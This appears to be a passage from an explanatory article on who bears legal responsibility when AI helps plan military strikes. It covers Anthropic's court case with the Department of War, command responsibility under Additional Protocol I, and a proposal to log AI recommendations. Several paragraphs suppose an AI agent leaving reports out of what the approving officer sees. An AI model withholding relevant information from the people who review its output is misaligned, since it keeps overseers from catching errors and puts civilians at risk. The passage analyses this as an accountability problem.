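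Lin's ruling was still in effect after the appeals decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

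The argument over who decides is narrower than Hegseth's language suggests. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions prevented the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven, where it helped staff plan strikes that people then approved. Banning only fully autonomous weapons would not set how much checking those people do. Nor does allowing "any lawful use", because the law requires feasible precautions but doesn't specify how long a review must take.

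### When the approver could not have known

Command responsibility makes military superiors answerable for crimes committed by their subordinates. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, report them.

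The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to software because a program is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. The doctrine also applies only if somebody has committed one. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a building after seeing two-day-old images of guards and military lorries, but the navy moved out yesterday and a clinic moved in overnight. If the officer took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the building was military, the officer has probably committed no crime, and in that case a superior would have none to answer for either.

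The case changes if a note about the clinic was in another database that the officer had no time to search. The officer still could not realistically have known, but other people set the seven-minute limit and left the databases unconnected. The duty to take precautions covers those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so an investigation should ask what these other people knew. If they had reports that reviewers kept missing such notes, their position is much worse than the officer's.

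AI agents could make this situation more common, because an officer can't be expected to know about a report that an agent left out. Criminal responsibility would then have to rest mainly on people who chose the agent, set its limits or ignored evidence that it was unreliable. Their responsibility could be difficult to prove, because a developer may have built the agent years earlier, a procurement office may have accepted it, and a commander may have used it in conditions nobody had tested.

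Commanders also have an incentive not to test their reviewers. A commander who plants errors in the review queue and learns that reviewers miss 40% of them may then have a duty to act, while one who never runs the test can more easily claim ignorance. The Rome Statute reduces this incentive by also covering military commanders who "should have known" of their forces' crimes, but the United States is not a party to it.

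A state can be responsible for a violation by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. If a headquarters breached its duty to verify targets because five offices each made a small mistake, the state may owe compensation even though no court could convict any of the five. In the case of the clinic that moved in overnight, there may have been no violation, and then any payment to the families would be voluntary.

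Investigators can tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never received it only if they know what the officer saw. The Cove proposes that, for each strike AI recommends, units record the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made. If an AI agent chooses which reports reach the officer, the record would also need to include the reports it left out. Without them, the officer could say in either case that they had approved the target on the information available.
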